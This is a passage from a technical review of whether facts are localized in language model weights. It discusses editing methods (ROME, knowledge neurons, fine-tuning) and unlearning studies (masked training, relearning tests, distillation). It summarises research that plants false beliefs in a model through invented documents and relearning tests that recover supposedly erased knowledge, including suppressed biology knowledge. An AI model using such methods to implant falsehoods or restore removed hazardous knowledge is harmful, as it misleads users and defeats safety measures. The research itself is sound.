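Arguably, neither identity matrix held a fact. Suppose instead that $W_1$ is still the identity but $W_2$ swaps the two coordinates, so $W_2$ alone turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. To make the network return $(1,0)$ for $(1,0)$, the editor can add the same $\Delta$ to $W_1$. $W_1$ then turns $(1,0)$ into $(0,1)$, and $W_2$ swaps it back. The input $(0,1)$ still gives $(1,0)$. The edit succeeds and leaves the other fact unchanged, even though $W_1$ contributed nothing to the original answer.

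Transformers aren't linear, so an edit to one layer rarely has an exact equivalent in another. But *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how the same thing can happen in a real model. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its neuron activity have no effect on its output. Activity in those dimensions can still differ between "Paris" and "Rome" because the MLP receives information about the city from earlier layers.

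A rank-one edit can connect this previously unused activity to a direction in the residual stream that later layers respond to. The MLP then supplies "Italy" through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway, one that the original model never used.

Makelov and colleagues tested this on ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, they could closely approximate the edits by intervening on a single direction of the MLP's neuron activity. When they removed the part of that direction that the original output matrix ignores, the intervention had almost no effect, with rewrite scores below 0.001. They don't consider this a fault in ROME, since an editing method can legitimately create a new pathway. But the edit's success doesn't show that the layer had stored the old fact.

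### Choosing attention heads for truthfulness

ROME's edits might work almost anywhere because facts about cities are easy to override. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with a broader behaviour and a different part of the model. They studied inference-time intervention, a method that makes a model more truthful by adjusting the outputs of a few attention heads. They tested it on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, with questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions.

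They trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to distinguish true answers from false ones, then chose the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers. The standard edit takes the difference between a head's average activity on true and false answers and adds a multiple of it to the head's output. They scored the model's answers by multiplying a truthfulness score by an informativeness score, so a model can't score well by giving noncommittal answers.

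This edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on 16 random sets of 16 heads ($p = 1.6\times10^{-8}$). By the usual standard of a matched control, this is strong evidence that the chosen heads have a special role in truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard edit with the best one they could find. If $o$ is the combined output of the heads in a layer and $W$ is the matrix that writes it to the residual stream $r$, the new edit is

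$$r_{\text{new}} = r + \langle a, o\rangle\,Wb$$

Here $b$ sets the direction of the change, and $\langle a,o\rangle$ sets its strength. For every head outside the chosen set, $b$ is zero. Gradient descent adjusts $a$ and $b$ to make true answers more likely relative to false ones.

The chosen heads now did about as well as the same kind of fine-tuning applied to all the heads. In many cases, the random sets did too, although they had mostly failed with the standard edit. Wang and Veitch also tried 24 randomly sampled heads one at a time. Five matched full fine-tuning, though none of the five had a particularly accurate classifier.

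The result for single heads weakens the case for localization less than the result for sets of 16 does. If editing a random head succeeds about one time in five, and editing the right head would always succeed, then success at a head named in advance would still multiply the odds that it is the right head by nearly five. The edits were also less local than they sound, because Wang and Veitch restrict $b$ but not $a$ to the chosen heads. The strength of an edit to one head can therefore depend on the activity of all 32 heads in its layer.

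A defender of localization can also argue that the standard edit was the better test. That edit is weak and can only move a head's output along a direction that already distinguishes true answers from false ones, so its success depends partly on what the head normally does. An optimized edit can build a new pathway, as in the two-matrix example, so its success shows only that a head can influence truthfulness. On this view, the difference between chosen and random heads under the standard edit was informative, even though it disappeared when the edits were optimized.

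Wang and Veitch anticipate part of this reply. The classifiers and the standard edit rely on the same activations, so a head whose activity barely distinguishes true from false answers will have both an inaccurate classifier and a noisy editing direction. Editing that head may fail because the direction is bad rather than because the head is unimportant. Giving random heads equally reliable directions would help separate the two explanations. After optimization, the chosen heads still kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads may matter for what the model "knows" without being special for what it writes.

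### Storage and control

Hase and colleagues draw a similar distinction between storing a fact and controlling what a model says about it. They hypothesize that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". A researcher might correctly find that the country can be recovered from the activity in one layer, that a second layer has the largest effect when the model answers, and that editing a third is the easiest way to change the answer.

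This defends causal tracing against the charge that it gives wrong answers, since nobody should have expected it to predict the best layer to edit. But it also gives up the argument Meng and colleagues made for their account of storage. If storage and control are separate, a successful edit at layer 17 no longer supports the claim that layer 17 stored the fact, and Hase and colleagues accept this. Oracle localization experiments, in which researchers put the knowledge in a known place themselves, would provide better evidence about storage.

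*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) offers a different defence, arguing that causal tracing selects the wrong components. In its account, some components look up facts and others extract the answer from what was retrieved. For edits to CounterFact facts, causal tracing selected a larger share of the extraction weights than of the lookup weights, and the paper argues that this makes edits less robust. If so, a better account of the mechanism could still improve editing. But the comparison doesn't test that account independently, because the paper's own earlier analysis determined which components counted as lookup.

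### Knowledge neurons

Damai Dai and colleagues made an even more specific claim about storage in 2022. They argued that a fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons", typically two to five, which a researcher can identify and then suppress or amplify. The method scores a neuron with activation $\bar w_i$ by

$$\alpha_i = \bar w_i\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(y\mid w_i=\gamma\bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\,d\gamma$$

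where $P(y)$ is the probability of the right answer. The integral adds up the change in that probability as the neuron's activation rises from zero to its normal value, with everything else free to respond. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the result is simply the probability with the neuron on minus the probability with it off. Choosing neurons with high scores and then showing that switching one off lowers the same probability is therefore no extra evidence. A useful test has to involve different prompts, or a change in the model's actual answer.

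*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to grammar. In BERT, an early Google language model, one neuron was associated with the plural words "these" and "those", and another with "this" and "that". These neurons were as localized as those for facts and lay in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "several" and "various", which the researchers had not used to find it.

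Suppressing the neurons also affected "scattered", which often appears before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. Suppression shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of cases. They also cite an earlier evaluation in which knowledge-neuron edits to facts succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

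They also tested ROME. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as Canada's capital. Across two datasets of capitals, ROME changed this model's direct answer at least 96% of the time but changed the reversed statement only about a quarter of the time. Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME's edits work in one direction and that changing the reversed statement takes a second edit, so this failure fits their account. Its failures with synonyms are harder to explain. For example, an edit that made the model recommend a lawyer for people with a toothache did not change its answer for people with "tooth pain".

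Niu and colleagues agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing but reject their broader suggestion that better mechanistic understanding may not help people change a model. They think the problem is that existing accounts are too simple. ROME edits only an MLP, even though Meng and colleagues' own account gives attention an essential role. Niu and colleagues expect an account of the whole circuit to lead to better control, but they don't demonstrate this.

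### Fine-tuning as the competitor

Fine-tuning is the obvious black-box alternative to these methods, since it can install a new answer without any theory of where the old one was stored. In Meng and colleagues' comparison, it either damaged similar facts or failed on rephrased prompts. Researchers treated it as a weak baseline for several years. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results to how researchers had been running it. They usually trained a model on one fact until it had memorized it, then moved on to the next, so later facts overwrote earlier ones. Standard fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set repeatedly in small batches.

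Changing only the order of training, while still training on one fact at a time, raised one version's success on 1,000 facts from 75.3% to 99.7% in Llama-3-8B and from 41.1% to 100% in Mistral-7B. Yang and colleagues then separately fine-tuned 160 places in Llama-3-8B, using five module choices in each of its 32 layers. In nearly every case, the model learned the new answers almost perfectly.

The choice of layer did matter for other reasons. Edits to early layers carried over best to rephrased questions, while edits to later layers best preserved the model's general abilities. Yang and colleagues settled on layer 22 for Llama, layer 23 for Mistral and layer 6 for Qwen2.5-7B. They chose these by trying every layer and measuring the results, which doesn't require knowing what any layer does.

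They then compared this method with others on 3,000 edits. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of edits that succeeded on the original question, and the second is the percentage that also succeeded on a rephrased one. AlphaEdit builds on ROME and is designed to leave existing knowledge unchanged, and RLEdit trains a separate network to produce the weight changes.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
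|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 26.2 / 23.3 | 24.3 / 19.6 | 39.6 / 32.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 / 40.6 | 3.3 / 3.0 | 2.7 / 2.3 |
| RLEdit | 66.7 / 59.4 | 26.1 / 19.5 | 54.6 / 47.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 99.0 / 75.8 | 98.9 / 49.6 | 98.9 / 74.4 |

Fine-tuning had the highest success rate on the original prompts in all nine combinations of model and dataset that Yang and colleagues tried, and on rephrased prompts in six. On CounterFact, it did worse than MEMIT on the rephrased prompts in two of the three models, scoring 11.8% against MEMIT's 40.9% on Qwen. Yang and colleagues attribute this to extra training text that MEMIT uses to handle irrelevant words before a prompt, and report that fine-tuning overtakes MEMIT when it is given the same kind of text.

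The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of location, because fine-tuning could revisit all 3,000 facts many times while the other methods received them in sequence. AlphaEdit's scores of about 3% also came from models that had lost most of their general abilities, so they reflect the damage from thousands of accumulated edits more than the choice of layer. But the results do remove one argument for locate-then-edit, that it succeeds where methods without a theory of storage fail. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) similarly found that simple fine-tuning with LoRA consistently beat specialized editing methods on a large set of factual updates. Letting the model look facts up in an external store beat both by a wide margin, though each answer took more computation.

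Both studies count an edit as successful if the model gives the new answer. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used stricter tests. They inserted 24 false facts into Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then checked whether the model used the fact when writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs, and whether it held to the fact when another model argued against it. AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all the tests, and often installed one consequence of a fact without the others. Fine-tuning on ordinary web text mixed with 40,000 invented documents that treated the false fact as true often produced beliefs that survived these tests.

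Fine-tuning gave the model far more information than AlphaEdit did. AlphaEdit works with single-sentence claims, and Slocum and colleagues had to adapt it. The difference in results may therefore come from the documents rather than from where the weights changed. Fine-tuning also had limits, since it evidently did not remove the model's earlier knowledge. After training on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but it could still identify the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

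## Does unlearning work better when aimed at the weights that hold the knowledge?

An edit can override a fact from a layer that never stored it, so a successful edit is weak evidence of where the fact was. Unlearning looks like a stricter test, because removing a fact, rather than just stopping the model from stating it, would seem to require changing the weights that hold it. Two teams tested this by planting knowledge in weights they had chosen, and they reached opposite conclusions. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found that training the weights that held the knowledge worked no better than training others. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) found that a simple method became very effective once they specified which weights to change.

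### Objectives for forgetting

An unlearning method starts from two sets of examples. The forget set contains what the model should lose, such as questions and answers about one author, and the retain set is a sample of what it should keep. Ideally, the result would match a model that had never trained on the forget set. Retraining from scratch without that set produces exactly such a model, but it usually costs too much when the model is large.

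The simplest objective, gradient difference, lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GD}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ has no upper limit. Pushing the probability of an answer from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles its loss, even though the model had already nearly stopped giving that answer. The extra weight changes can damage the model's other abilities.

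Negative preference optimization (NPO) avoids this. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer $y$ in the forget set, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability before unlearning, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\beta\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Differentiating this shows that NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent on each answer, multiplied by

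$$\frac{2p^\beta}{p^\beta+p_{\text{ref}}^\beta}$$

The factor starts at 1. With $\beta=0.5$, it falls to 0.18 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, so the method mostly leaves alone answers the model has already lost.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. It picks a random direction $u$ and trains the model so that, at one layer, the residual stream on forget examples moves towards $c\,u$, where $c$ is a constant:

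$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t\in x}\big\lVert h^{(\ell)}(t)-c\,u\big\rVert^2\right]$$

A second term usually holds the activity on retain examples close to its original values.

Any of these objectives can change every weight in the model. Localized unlearning adds a mask $m$, with a 1 for each weight that training may change and a 0 for the rest:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\big(m\odot\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\big)$$

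For a matched control, the researcher only has to move the 1s somewhere else.

### Scoring the whole trade-off

Forgetting more usually means losing more of what the model should keep. Suppose method A removes 90% of the forget set and keeps 80% of the retain set, while method B removes 70% and keeps 95%. Neither is plainly better, because they differ in how much they forget. If a weaker setting of A removes 70% and keeps 97%, then A is better at that level of forgetting, and the first comparison missed this because it used a stronger setting.

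Lee and colleagues therefore compare methods over a range of strengths. They measure memory by extraction strength, which is roughly one minus the share of an answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest correctly. If the model needs the first two words of a ten-word answer, its extraction strength is 0.8. They run each method until forgetting is nearly complete, then blend the new weights $\theta$ with the original weights $\theta_o$:

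$$(1-\alpha)\,\theta_o+\alpha\,\theta$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 gives 21 models that have forgotten to different degrees. Plotting retention against forgetting for these models gives a curve, and the area under it is the method's trade-off score. A second score measures forgetting when the model has lost 5% of its general usefulness.

### Random neurons on invented authors

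Lee and colleagues' main experiments used TOFU, a dataset of 4,000 questions and answers about fictitious authors, whom the models can't have known about beforehand. The models had to forget a tenth of the questions and answers.

The team first tried three existing localization methods. Each ranked the MLP neurons, and training could change only the output directions (the columns of $W_2$) of the top 10%. Activations selects neurons that are strongly active on the forget set and have long output vectors. MemFlex selects neurons whose gradients for forgetting are large and point in a different direction from those for retaining. WAGLE scores a weight's contribution to forgetting and subtracts a penalty for interfering with retention. The control was a random 10% of neurons. The three methods and the control all used NPO.

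| Neurons trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trade-off | Llama-3.1-8B, forgetting at 95% usefulness | OLMo2-7B, trade-off | OLMo2-7B, forgetting at 95% usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

Higher scores are better in every column, so −14 beats −16. Random choice scored highest in all of them. However, its lead over WAGLE in the first column is smaller than its own variation between runs, so it is safer to call it "no worse" than "better" there.

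Lee and colleagues set the learning rate so that forgetting was nearly complete. The neurons chosen by the localization methods Activations and WAGLE needed only a sixth of the rate that random neurons did, which suggests that the chosen neurons had more influence on the answers about forgotten authors. Presumably they also had more influence on the answers that the model was supposed to keep.

Lee and colleagues had changed MemFlex and WAGLE to rank whole neurons, which neither was designed to do. They therefore repeated the test with WAGLE's original procedure, which ranks individual weights and trains the top 80%. Random weights again did slightly better on the trade-off (0.536 against 0.532), and their lead was clearer on the second score. But two sets that each contain 80% of the weights must share most of them, so the choice of weights could make little difference in this version.

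These results have two possible explanations: the methods may have found the wrong neurons, or finding the right ones may not help. An oracle localization experiment can distinguish them:

1. Train a model on the retain set only. This is the ideal that unlearning should restore.
2. Pick 10% of the MLP neurons at random, and train the model on the forget set while changing only their output directions.
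3. Unlearn the forget set by training those same neurons.
4. Separately, unlearn it by training a different random 10%, none of which took part in learning it.

The team did this with four objectives and five random seeds. Besides NPO and RMU, they used weighted gradient ascent (WGA), which concentrates on tokens that the model still predicts confidently, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the original answer. These are the trade-off scores:

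| Objective | Llama, true neurons | Llama, other neurons | OLMo2, true neurons | OLMo2, other neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

No difference between true and other neurons was statistically significant on either score (every p-value was above 0.3). With five seeds, that alone wouldn't prove the two equal, but the sizes of the differences are more persuasive. Changing the objective moved OLMo2's score by as much as 0.2, while changing the neurons never moved an average by more than 0.007. A smaller test on invented phone numbers and email addresses gave the same result (0.482 for the true neurons and 0.473 for others, p = 0.44).

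Lee and colleagues considered whether the objectives were the problem, since all four set a goal but not how training should reach it. They tried specifying exactly what to restore by training each MLP layer's output to match that of the ideal model from the first step. The other neurons could reproduce those outputs about as well as the true neurons could.

Simple arithmetic shows how this is possible. Suppose that learning about an author added a vector $\delta$ to the output direction of neuron 1, and that questions about the author give neuron 1 an activation of 2. The layer's output then shifts by $2\delta$. If neuron 7 has an activation of 1 on the same questions, subtracting $2\delta$ from its output direction cancels the shift. The change would do harm on inputs that activate neuron 7 but not neuron 1. Lee and colleagues' retention scores indicate that this harm was no greater than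 that from training the true neurons.

After this cancellation, neuron 1 still holds everything it learned. The model's answers can't show whether knowledge was cancelled or removed, but further training might, because it could disturb neuron 7 and let the old answer through. Researchers check for this with relearning tests. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger proposed retraining a model on some of the facts it had supposedly lost and checking whether other lost facts, which can't be guessed from the first group, come back. If they do, the model must have kept them, because the retraining didn't supply them. Lee and colleagues didn't run a relearning test.

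### Personal details in known weights

Boglioni and colleagues planted the personal details of invented people in two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They divided 1,200 people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of each model's individual weights, leaving out the last two layers and a few other parts. They then continued each model's original training on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Text about a person could change only the weights assigned to that person's group, while ordinary text could change every weight. When each group had only 1% or 2% of the weights, the models could not memorize the details reliably.

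Three groups supplied the forget set and three supplied the retain set, so the details to be forgotten lay in a known 15% of the eligible weights. The team tested AlphaEdit, MemFlex, SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model) and a method of their own, OracleGrad, which applies gradient difference only to the 15% of weights that hold the forget set.

To measure how well a method aimed, they scored each weight by how much unlearning had changed it, or by how far unlearning had reversed the change from planting. They then calculated the probability that a random weight inside the true region scores higher than a random weight outside it, a statistic known as AUC. Perfect aim gives 1 and no aim gives 0.5. They tried several ways of scoring the weights and reported each method's best result. These are the results for email addresses:

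| Method | AUC, 1B | Forget set still correct, 1B (%) | Change in MMLU, 1B | AUC, 7B | Forget set still correct, 7B (%) | Change in MMLU, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | +0.1 | 0.500 | 37.1 | +0.2 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | −1.5 | 0.500 | 1.6 | −1.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | −1.8 | 0.512 | 9.8 | −28.8 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | −1.2 | 0.911 | 1.6 | −1.5 |

"Still correct" is the share of answer tokens that the model gets right. By this measure, SimNPO and OracleGrad kept all of the retain set, while AlphaEdit lost much of it.

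SimNPO did well even though the weights it changed had little to do with where the addresses were stored. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can stop giving an answer without any change aimed at where that answer is stored. OracleGrad was allowed to change only the weights that stored the addresses, so its high AUC is expected, and the more useful result is how well it unlearned them.

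For the relearning test, Boglioni and colleagues trained each unlearned model on the details of other invented people, then repeatedly asked it about the 100 people whose details it should have forgotten. The models recovered many email addresses after AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer after SimNPO and fewest after OracleGrad. The team concludes that precisely targeting the weights that hold knowledge is linked to really erasing it.

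Their results for other details weaken this conclusion. For numeric fields, SimNPO resisted relearning as well as OracleGrad did, with an AUC of only about 0.515. MemFlex leaked no phone numbers on the 7B model, with an AUC of 0.500. Precise targeting was therefore not necessary to keep those details hidden, at least under a test that Boglioni and colleagues call straightforward. OracleGrad was also not always the best at the initial forgetting. On the 7B model, 11.0% of the tokens in phone numbers were still correct after OracleGrad, compared with 1.1% after SimNPO.

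The test was also lenient because the forget and retain sets always concerned different kinds of detail. A model might have to forget some people's email addresses while keeping other people's driver's licence numbers, so a method that made the model bad at all questions about email addresses would have scored well. The team chose this arrangement because some methods did poorly when both sets contained the same kind of detail.

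### What separates the two experiments

Lee and colleagues, and Boglioni and colleagues, both knew where the knowledge was, but they differed in almost everything else:

| | Lee and colleagues | Boglioni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Output directions of whole MLP neurons | Individual weights in attention and MLPs |
| Size of the true region | 10% of neurons | 15% of eligible weights |
| Planting | Short training on the forget set alone, at the end | Long training mixed with ordinary text |
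| Comparison for the true region | Same objective, other neurons, same number | Different methods with different objectives |
| Measure | Answers | Answers and relearning |

OracleGrad differs from SimNPO in its objective, in changing only 15% of the weights, and in changing the correct 15%. Any of these could explain its better results. Changing fewer weights probably helps protect general abilities whichever weights are chosen, which might explain why SimNPO lost 28.8 points on MMLU and OracleGrad lost only 1.5. Boglioni and colleagues don't report running gradient difference with a random mask of the same size or with no mask, so their experiment can't separate the benefit of changing few weights from the benefit of changing the right ones.

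The details in the retain set also lie in known weights, all of which the true mask avoids. An ordinary random mask would include some of them and might do worse for that reason alone. The fairest control would be a random mask that draws its 15% from weights that hold neither the forget set nor the retain set.

Such a control could plausibly do well on answers, because the masks scatter each group's weights at random through every matrix. A typical neuron therefore has some weights inside the true region and many outside it, and those outside can cancel what their neighbours contribute, as neuron 7 did in the example above.

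The two sets of results would fit together if location did not affect whether unlearning suppresses answers but did affect whether they stay suppressed. This could well be right, but neither experiment tests it. Lee and colleagues compared locations but did not test relearning, which Boglioni and colleagues tested without comparing locations. Running each team's test on the other's models would settle the question for planted knowledge.

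This might still not settle the question for ordinary knowledge. Normal training can spread a fact over all of a model's weights, and both teams had to prevent this. Lee and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to models trained without the restriction. Boglioni and colleagues concede that memories in ordinary models may not be very localized.

### Relearning with random controls

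*Mechanistic Unlearning* comes closer to the missing comparison, and it uses real facts instead of planted ones: the sports played by 1,567 athletes. The researchers studied three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained simple classifiers on each layer's activity and found that the athlete's sport becomes readable between roughly layers 2 and 8. They took the MLPs in those layers to be where the model looks up the sport, and compared training those MLPs with training the components that causal tracing selects.

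Researchers edited models to give the wrong sport for a chosen set of athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half the set and tested them on the other half. Models edited in the lookup MLPs recovered about 20% of their old answers, while those edited in the components selected by causal tracing recovered up to 63%.

The paper's main text compares these two with training the whole model. Its appendix adds three controls (training a random set of components, a random set of MLPs, and all the MLPs) and describes them and the whole-model baseline as "competitive" with the lookup MLPs. So the large difference shows that causal tracing was a bad guide, which fits the earlier results on editing, but it is much weaker evidence that finding the lookup MLPs helped. In tests on CounterFact, no method let the models relearn more than 7%, so the test couldn't distinguish between the methods.

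Another experiment tried to make the models forget who plays basketball. The researchers asked about the athletes in the original wording and again as a multiple-choice question:

| Weights trained | Still answers "basketball" (%) | Same, multiple choice (%) | Other athletes correct (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 | 99.5 | 61.3 |
| Causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 | 99.8 | 61.1 |
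| Attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 | 100.0 | 60.2 |
| Random components | 95.2 | 82.2 | 98.0 | 61.2 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 | 99.4 | 60.6 |
| Whole model | 0.0 | 19.6 | 98.5 | 59.5 |

Training random components failed completely here, but the choice of learning rate may explain this. The researchers tuned the rate for the lookup MLPs, for causal tracing and for the whole model, then reused the causal tracing rate for the random components. This can make the comparison unfair. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, random neurons needed six times the learning rate of some located ones.

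Training the lookup MLPs gave the lowest score on the multiple-choice test, 11%. The ideal score is about 25%, because a model that knew nothing about an athlete would pick basketball from four sports about a quarter of the time. The lower score suggests that the model had learned to avoid answering "basketball", and a model can only avoid the right answer if something in it still distinguishes these athletes from others.

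The researchers also looked for the old answers inside the edited models. Classifiers could still identify the true sport from the early layers after edits based on causal tracing, but were much less able to after edits to the lookup MLPs. Part of this difference is automatic, because causal tracing often selected late layers, and changing a late layer can't affect what an early one computes.

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison with image classifiers in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They examined SalUn, a popular method that trains only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. They made a small network forget one class of image at a time by training it on wrong labels, changing only whether they used SalUn's mask, a random mask of equal size or no mask.

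In each case the network's accuracy on the forgotten class fell to zero. To see what information remained, Habbati and colleagues averaged the network's internal features over five images of the class and checked how many other images of it lay closest to that average. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this recovered 93.2% of images with SalUn's mask, 93.9% with the random mask and 93.6% with no mask. It recovered 41.5% with a network that had never seen the class. They tested for equivalence and found the three conditions equivalent to within five percentage points. This is stronger evidence of equality than the lack of a significant difference in Lee and colleagues' results.

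They traced this to SalUn's masks. The masks for different classes overlapped with each other about as much as with a mask for the retain set, so the method was hardly locating the class. About 92% of the gradient's energy was in the late layers regardless of the mask. This is evidence against using gradient size to locate a class, but it doesn't show whether knowing the true location would help unlearning.

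Habbati and colleagues then froze the final block of layers and the output layer, which forced all the changes into earlier layers. The network again stopped naming the class (0 to 4% accuracy), but a simple classifier could still pick the class out from the network's features. On CIFAR-100, with its 100 finer classes, recovery by averaging was 59.0% with this mask and 25.5% with SalUn's. SalUn's figure matched a network that had never seen the class, even though the class was still easy to pick out. Someone relying only on recovery by averaging would have concluded that SalUn had found the right layers and erased the class.

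Other work reports clearer gains from localization. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, choose weights that are critical for the examples to be forgotten and fine-tune only those weights on the retain set. They report better trade-offs than with earlier localization strategies, across several datasets and unlearning algorithms. But the earlier strategies are a weak baseline if they tend to do worse than choosing weights at random, as they did in Lee and colleagues' tests.

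### Reading the contents of weights

Sometimes researchers can see what a weight vector holds. Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, translated MLP vectors into the words they promote and collected hundreds that were dominated by a single concept ("concept vectors") from two language models. Standard unlearning methods hardly changed these vectors, even when the models no longer generated text about the concept. Directly ablating the vectors removed the knowledge and made it harder to recover with adversarial prompts.

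This is some of the best evidence that location matters, because the intervention depended on what the vectors contained and its effects outlasted a change of prompt. However, it covers only concepts that have a readable vector, and these may be unusually localized. Boglioni and colleagues also point out that if researchers use an attribution method to locate knowledge, testing whether unlearning reached that location measures agreement with the method, and both could be wrong. Hong and colleagues' ablation results partly address this problem, because ablating a vector with no relevant content would not have removed the knowledge. But the neurons in the example above show that a part of the model can affect an answer without storing it.

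Unlearning can also target interpretable features found by sparse autoencoders. In 2024 Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy used this approach to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in two small Gemma models. Setting biology features to zero did little, so they had to push the features to negative values. Suppressing a single feature could remove the answers to some questions with few side effects. But suppressing enough features to cover several topics had side effects at least as large as those of RMU, which pushes activity in a random direction.

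### Knowledge that shares its weights

Knowing exactly which weights hold a fact would be of limited use if the same weights hold other facts. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) tested localization methods on text planted in chosen weights and on text that models had memorized in ordinary training. The methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorized passage, but removing those neurons often damaged the memory of other passages too, as *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) notes in reviewing this work. *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2026) identifies the same problem in methods that use only the forget set, and proposes also measuring how much each weight matters to similar examples that the model should keep.

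Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, directly tested how shared representations affect unlearning. They trained six language models with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. For part of the training, which varied between models, biology articles could change only a small set of weights, and some other articles were processed without those weights. The more of this training a model had, the more its activity on biology differed from its activity on everything else.

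They then made every model forget biology, using unlearning methods that had no information about how the models had been trained. They compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. With WGA and RMU, the most disentangled models had about a quarter of the damage that the most entangled one did. With a third method, which pushes the weights away from their starting values, the most entangled model had 1.3 times the damage of the most disentangled ones, and the uncertainties overlapped.

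So unlearning became easier without being aimed at particular weights. This complicates the interpretation of LACUNA, whose models keep the details to be forgotten and the details to be retained in separate weights. This separation alone can't explain OracleGrad's advantage over the other methods, since they all worked on the same models. But it may explain why precise aim is so effective there, and ordinary models don't have it. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties of the models too. It did concentrate biology knowledge in fewer weights, so their results don't entirely separate the effect of sharing weights from the effect of where the knowledge is located.

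A developer who expects to need unlearning could train the model to store knowledge separately from the start. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that image classifiers memorize odd examples in a small number of neurons spread over many layers. It also introduced a training method that gives each example a few neurons of its own. Switching those neurons off cut accuracy on deliberately mislabelled CIFAR-10 images from 99% to 3%, with little effect on correctly labelled ones. Because the developers of such a network chose where it stores memorized examples, their success at removing them is no evidence that anyone can find memorized examples in a normally trained network.

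### Removing knowledge without finding it

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) makes unlearning harder to reverse without locating the weights that hold the knowledge. It first applies an ordinary unlearning method, such as gradient difference or RMU, which makes the model stop using the unwanted knowledge. It then trains a new model, with the same architecture and random starting weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model was much more resistant to relearning than the suppressed one, although the improvement was smaller for arithmetic when the first step used RMU.

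In one of its experiments, the researchers trained two models to match the outputs of a model with the desired behaviour. The lost abilities came back easily when they trained the original model this way, but not when they trained a randomly initialized one. The target behaviour was the same, so the difference must have come from what was already in the weights. This supports the idea that suppressed knowledge survives in the original weights, but it also shows that training a randomly initialized model can get rid of that knowledge without anyone knowing which weights hold it.

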